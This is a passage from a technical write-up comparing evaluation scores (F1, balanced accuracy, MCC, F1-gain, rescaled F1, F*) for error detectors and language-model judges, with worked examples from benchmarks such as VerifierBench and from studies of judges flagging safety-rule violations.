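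*BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of biology lab protocols for errors, still uses ordinary F1, with "error" as the positive class. A detector that passed every step would be 88.5% accurate, so 11.5% of the steps are wrong. A detector that flagged every step would therefore have an F1 of only 0.21.

Even two scores called balanced F1 may not be comparable. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 proofs of university-level theorems and published two versions of the score. The first counts only the verdict. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones, scoring 0.76. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96.4% and rejected only 37.9%, scoring 0.54. The second version also requires the model's reasons to match the experts', and GPT-5.5's score drops to 0.65 because it rejected many invalid proofs for the wrong reasons.

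## Scores that give flagging everything no credit, and what each one costs

Some scores give a detector that flags everything the same value at every error rate. The table applies four of them, and ordinary F1, to that detector, the careful detector (r = 0.60, f = 0.05) and the over-flagging one (r = 0.95, f = 0.70). All values are calculated, and cells with three numbers give the scores at error rates of 10%, 50% and 80%.

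| Score | Careful | Over-flagging | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.59, 0.73, 0.74 | 0.23, 0.72, 0.89 | 0.18, 0.67, 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 at every rate | 0.625 at every rate | 0.5 at every rate |
| MCC | 0.54, 0.59, 0.44 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 by convention |
| F1-gain | 0.92, 0.63, −0.38 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.53 | 0.5 at every rate |
| Rescaled F1 | 0.49, 0.18, −1.30 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.05 | 0 at every rate |

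Balanced accuracy and MCC rank the careful detector first at all three error rates. F1-gain and rescaled F1, like F1, rank it last at an 80% error rate.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is (r + 1 − f)/2, so it doesn't depend on the error rate. A detector that flags at random has r equal to f on average, so it scores 0.5 however often it flags. The balanced F1 used in the mathematics benchmarks is also independent of the error rate, but it falls more than balanced accuracy does when one of the detector's two accuracies is low.

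Researchers often rescale balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. The rescaled score is r − f, known in medicine as Youden's J. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, illustrate it with students who copy some of the correct answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. A student's J equals the share of answers they copied, no matter how many of the correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes".

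In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using balanced accuracy to choose language-model judges. They want a score that, unlike F1, doesn't change with the error rate, doesn't depend on which label counts as positive, and gives equal weight to mistakes on both labels.

Their main argument is about using judges to estimate how often different models do something, such as break a safety rule. If a model breaks the rule in a share x of its responses, the judge flags a share rx + f(1 − x). The gap between two models' flagged shares is therefore r − f times the gap between their true shares. Suppose one model breaks the rule 10% of the time and another 20%. The careful detector would flag 10.5% and 16% of their responses, a gap of 5.5 points. The over-flagging detector would flag 72.5% and 75%, a gap of 2.5 points, and a detector that flags everything would show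 no gap.

Collot and colleagues give an example from their own data in which one judge scores better on F1 and another on balanced accuracy. Of 1,000 responses, 83 broke a rule.

| | Violations caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

They call judge A the correct choice. That is reasonable for comparing models, but judge A raises four more false alarms for each additional violation it catches. A moderator who has to read every flagged response might well prefer judge B.

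They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of the choices, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's r and f at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are rarely that bad, so the advantage over F1 may be smaller in practice.

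### VerifierBench

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use r − f, written as a percentage, as the main score in *VerifierBench*. They asked models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as exchanging an item for a customer or fixing a bug. They then ran each program on hidden solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0.

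The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1, with GPT-6-astra first. All of them rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. GPT-6-astra's programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones.

F1 would have hidden much of this. Since 69% of the solutions are invalid, rejecting everything has an F1 of 0.81 on the "wrong" label. A rough calculation, which treats the published averages over tasks as if they applied to the whole set of solutions, gives these results:

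| Model | Invalid rejected | Valid accepted | VerifierBench score | Approximate F1 on "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2% | 65.5% | 44.8 | 0.81 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 95.4% | 27.4% | 22.8 | 0.83 |

Doubao's programs accept barely a quarter of the valid solutions, but they would have the higher F1.

The VerifierBench score also doesn't show whether false rejections come from programs that reject everything or from programs that reject only some valid solutions. A model that writes perfect programs for 60% of tasks and programs that reject everything for the other 40% would score 60, and so would a model whose programs all reject every invalid solution and accept 60% of the valid ones. The first model's failures would be much easier to find, because running each program on one known valid solution would expose them. In the records Yin and colleagues analyzed for nine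 models, programs that rejected every solution to a task caused between 88% and 96% of the false rejections.

### How MCC differs

Like any correlation, MCC is a covariance, here of the detector's labels with the true ones, divided by the product of the standard deviations. If s is the share of items flagged, the covariance is pr − ps. Substituting s = pr + (1 − p)f turns this into p(1 − p)(r − f). The standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) and √(s(1 − s)), so

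MCC = (r − f) × √(p(1 − p) / (s(1 − s))).

MCC is therefore r − f multiplied by a factor that depends on the error rate and on how often the detector flags. When 80% of the answers are wrong, the careful detector flags 49% of the items, which gives a factor of 0.80 and lowers its score from an r − f of 0.55 to an MCC of 0.44. The over-flagging detector flags 90% of the items, and its factor of 1.33 raises its score from 0.25 to 0.33.

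If a detector flags everything, s is 1 and the MCC formula becomes 0/0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) justify setting MCC to 0 in this case by replacing the empty cells of the results table with a tiny number and showing that MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks.

A detector that flags almost everything can still do quite well on MCC. In an example from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier labels 90,010 of 90,011 items positive, including 10 of the 11 negatives. Its r − f is only 0.09, but its MCC is 0.30 because the single item it passes is negative. An MCC of 0.30 can therefore mean very different things on different test sets.

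For the same reason, they advise against using MCC to compare results from different test sets, even though they prefer it overall. A classifier that labels 70% of each class correctly has an MCC of 0.4 if half the items are positive, but one that labels 80% correctly has an MCC of only 0.3 if 5% are positive. They recommend r − f for such comparisons.

On a single test set, though, the factor can be useful. The argument for balanced accuracy is based on the size of the gap a judge shows between two models, and leaves out how much that gap varies by chance. The random variation in the flagged share s is proportional to √(s(1 − s)), so a judge's ability to detect a small difference depends on (r − f)/√(s(1 − s)). At a given error rate, this ratio ranks judges in the same order as MCC.

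A second example from Collot and colleagues shows that the choice of score can change which judge is chosen. When 20% of responses are violations, one judge catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other responses. Another catches 20% with no false alarms. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.61 against 0.60, and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. The second has a higher MCC, at 0.41 against 0.35.

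Suppose each judge compares two models that break the rule in 15% and 25% of responses, using 1,000 responses from each. The measured gap between the models would be 2.0 times its standard error with the first judge and 2.3 times with the judge that has no false alarms. That judge would therefore rank the models correctly slightly more often, despite its lower balanced accuracy. The simulation didn't include MCC, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

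MCC's light penalty for cautious detectors was also a drawback in machine translation, where MCC favored a labeling that marked nearly every word OK.

### F1 on a different scale

Two other scores keep F1 but move its baseline. Flach and Kull define F1-gain as

F1-gain = (F1 − p) / ((1 − p) × F1).

The score (F1 − p)/((1 − p)F1), where p is the error rate, is 1 for perfect detection and 0 when F1 equals p. Flagging everything gives F1 = 2p/(1 + p), which makes the numerator p(1 − p)/(1 + p) and the denominator twice that, so the score is always 0.5.

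A gain of 0 is easy to beat, because it is the average score from flagging a share p of the items at random. Comparison with this random baseline made some detectors in ReaLMistake look better than they were. A detector needs a gain above 0.5 to beat flagging everything.

F1-gain is also the average of precision gain and recall gain. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − f/r, which doesn't depend on the error rate. It is 0.92 for the careful detector and 0.26 for the over-flagging one. Recall gain is 1 − (p/(1 − p)) × (1 − r)/r, which falls as errors become more common. For the careful detector, it drops from 0.93 at 10% errors to −1.67 at 80%, which makes its F1-gain negative.

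A simpler option is to subtract the score for flagging everything and divide by the room left above it:

rescaled F1 = (F1 − B) / (1 − B), where B = 2p/(1 + p).

Flagging everything then scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. When 80% of answers are wrong, the over-flagging detector's F1 of 0.89 becomes 0.05, which makes it much clearer how little the detector improves on flagging everything.

Both scores rise whenever F1 does, so they rank detectors on a single test set in the same order as F1. They can change the ranking when averaged over several test sets, because they give flagging everything the same score on each one. Flach and Kull argue that averaging ordinary F1 scores is a mistake, but that gains can safely be averaged.

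But very low scores can dominate such an average. A detector that flags nothing has a rescaled F1 of −0.22 at 10% errors and −8 at 80%, and its F1-gain is minus infinity at any error rate. A detector can also have a negative score and still be better than guessing. On GPT-4's fact verification in ReaLMistake, GPT-4-0613 missed most errors but raised no false alarms. Its rescaled F1 is −2.8, but its balanced accuracy is 0.53, slightly better than chance.

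### Which scores depend on the error rate

Opitz tested common scores for several properties, two of which matter most here. A score is prevalence-invariant if it stays the same when one label becomes more common but the detector's rates on each label don't change. It is chance-corrected if it has a known limit on what random labeling can score, and strictly chance-corrected if all random labeling scores the same. The table gives his results for two labels, plus a calculated row for F1 on "wrong".

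| Score | Prevalence-invariant | Random labeling scores |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | Yes | 0.5 |
| MCC | No | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | No | 0 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | No | At most 0.5 |
| Accuracy | No | No fixed limit |
| F1 on "wrong" | No | Up to 2p/(1 + p) |

Cohen's kappa is accuracy adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Of the standard scores Opitz analyzes, only balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, has all five properties he considered. He also reports that an extra mistake can sometimes raise MCC, but differentiating the formula shows that this can't happen with only two labels.

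He declines to name a best score because different uses call for different ones, but he wants researchers to justify their choice. He examined 42 papers that describe shared tasks in language processing. About 11% gave a sensible argument for their choice of score, while about 74% gave no argument or simply said that the score was standard.

Prevalence-invariance only helps if r and f stay the same as prevalence changes. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, tested a case where they don't. Li used the records of 6,214 people arrested in a Florida county to predict who would reoffend, and made 156 versions of the data with reoffending rates from 8% to 83%. Li retrained five models on each version, and they labeled more people positive as reoffending became more common. Balanced accuracy was therefore highest when the reoffending rate was near 50% and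 fell towards both extremes, while F1 rose steadily with the rate.

Balanced accuracy and MCC still ranked the models more consistently than F1. Across the 156 versions, the variance in logistic regression's rank was 2.2 under F1, 0.7 under MCC and 0.6 under balanced accuracy. It was 0.5 under plain accuracy, so a consistent ranking isn't necessarily a good one. The area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold, was the most consistent measure, but it needs a probability or score for each item, which many language-model judges don't provide.

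### The defence of F1

F1 includes precision, which users notice because it determines what share of flags are false. Balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is low. Chicco and colleagues describe a test that finds 100 of 101 sick patients and clears 95% of the 99,900 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.97, but it flags about 5,000 healthy people, so only 2% of its positive results are correct. Its F1 of 0.04 and MCC of 0.14 reflect this low precision. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a balanced accuracy of 0.88 as a citation checker, but if 2% of citations were faulty, about nine in ten of its flags would be false.

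Flach and Kull explain why reweighting accuracy can't fix this. When correct answers are very common, giving them less weight reduces the credit for passing them, but also the penalty for false alarms. When 2% of answers are wrong, there are 49 correct answers for every wrong one, so catching one more error raises balanced accuracy enough to offset 49 false alarms. For a detector with an F1 of 0.5, catching one more error raises F1 only enough to offset three.

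When errors are common, balanced accuracy has the opposite problem and rewards flagging too few answers. At 80% errors, one false alarm lowers the score as much as four missed errors. A calibrated detector that maximizes balanced accuracy flags an answer only if its chance of being wrong is above p, the overall error rate, so here it would pass an answer with a 75% chance of being wrong. Few people would want that answer to go unchecked. A calibrated detector that maximizes F1 would flag it, because its threshold is never above 0.5.

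F1 is easiest to defend when errors are about as rare in the test set as in actual use, because a low F1 then correctly indicates that a detector would produce too many false alarms or miss too many errors. It is much harder to defend when most answers in the test set are wrong, because the few right answers are then the ones a user most needs the detector to pass, and F1 gives no credit for passing them.

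Even when one class doesn't matter and F1 is suitable, Christen and colleagues want researchers to report precision and recall with it. They also object that F1 weights precision and recall differently for each detector, which they compare to measuring with an elastic ruler. F1 equals w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w is precision/(precision + recall). When 80% of answers are wrong, the weight on recall is 0.62 for the careful detector and 0.44 for flagging everything.

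But fixing the weights wouldn't solve the problem. With equal weights, which they suggest as a default, the careful detector scores 0.79 and flagging everything scores 0.90.

Another of their suggestions is to make every detector flag exactly as many items as there are errors. Detectors can then no longer flag everything, and random flagging scores only p on average. This requires detectors that can rank items from most to least suspicious.

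They recommend F*, which is TP/(TP + FP + FN), for researchers who want a more interpretable score. It is the share of wrong or flagged items that are both. F* ranks detectors in the same order as F1, but flagging everything scores exactly the error rate, p, so a reader can compare any detector's F* directly with p. For the careful detector at 80% errors, F* is 48/81, or 0.59, well below the 0.80 for flagging everything.

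### Three practical remedies

The easiest remedy is to print the score for flagging everything next to each F1. Calculating this baseline requires only the error rate, so readers can also do it for published papers. It would have exposed the problem in most of the benchmarks described so far. But it doesn't correct how F1 ranks detectors, and a detector that scores just above the baseline, like the over-flagging one at 80% errors, may be little better than flagging everything.

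Yin and colleagues similarly check the test set. Before using a task, they confirm that its test cases expose three trivial checkers: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution.

Reporting recall and the false positive rate gives more information. Readers can combine these two rates with the error rate to calculate every other score in this section. Opitz recommends reporting the recall for each label when there are only a few labels, because these numbers carry over to other data better than precision does. Collot and colleagues object that two numbers often don't settle which judge is better, since one may have the higher recall and another the higher specificity. The choice then depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and a single score would only hide that decision. Collot and colleagues also recommend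 looking at the full table of outcomes alongside balanced accuracy.

The third remedy is to recompute precision at the error rate expected in use, as Kim and colleagues did for citation checkers. This number is the most helpful one for deciding whether to adopt a detector, but it depends on an estimate of that error rate and on the detector's behavior staying the same. Williams notes that object detection researchers have recomputed precision at one standard rate so that results for different kinds of object are comparable. Recomputing F1 at a standard rate of 50% would help less, since flagging everything would still score 0.67.

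Opitz describes a way to estimate precision on new data without relying on the old false positive rate. Precision equals rp/s, and a developer can measure s, the share flagged, by running the detector on new, unlabeled answers. Suppose the careful detector is used where about 5% of answers are wrong. If its rates stay the same, it should flag 7.75% of all answers, with the precision of 0.39 calculated earlier. If it flags 20% instead, precision is about 0.15 and the false positive rate must have risen from 5% to about 18%. This assumes the developer's estimate of the error rate is roughly right and the detector still catches 60% of the errors. To check either assumption, people must label a sample of the new answers, including some that the detector passed.
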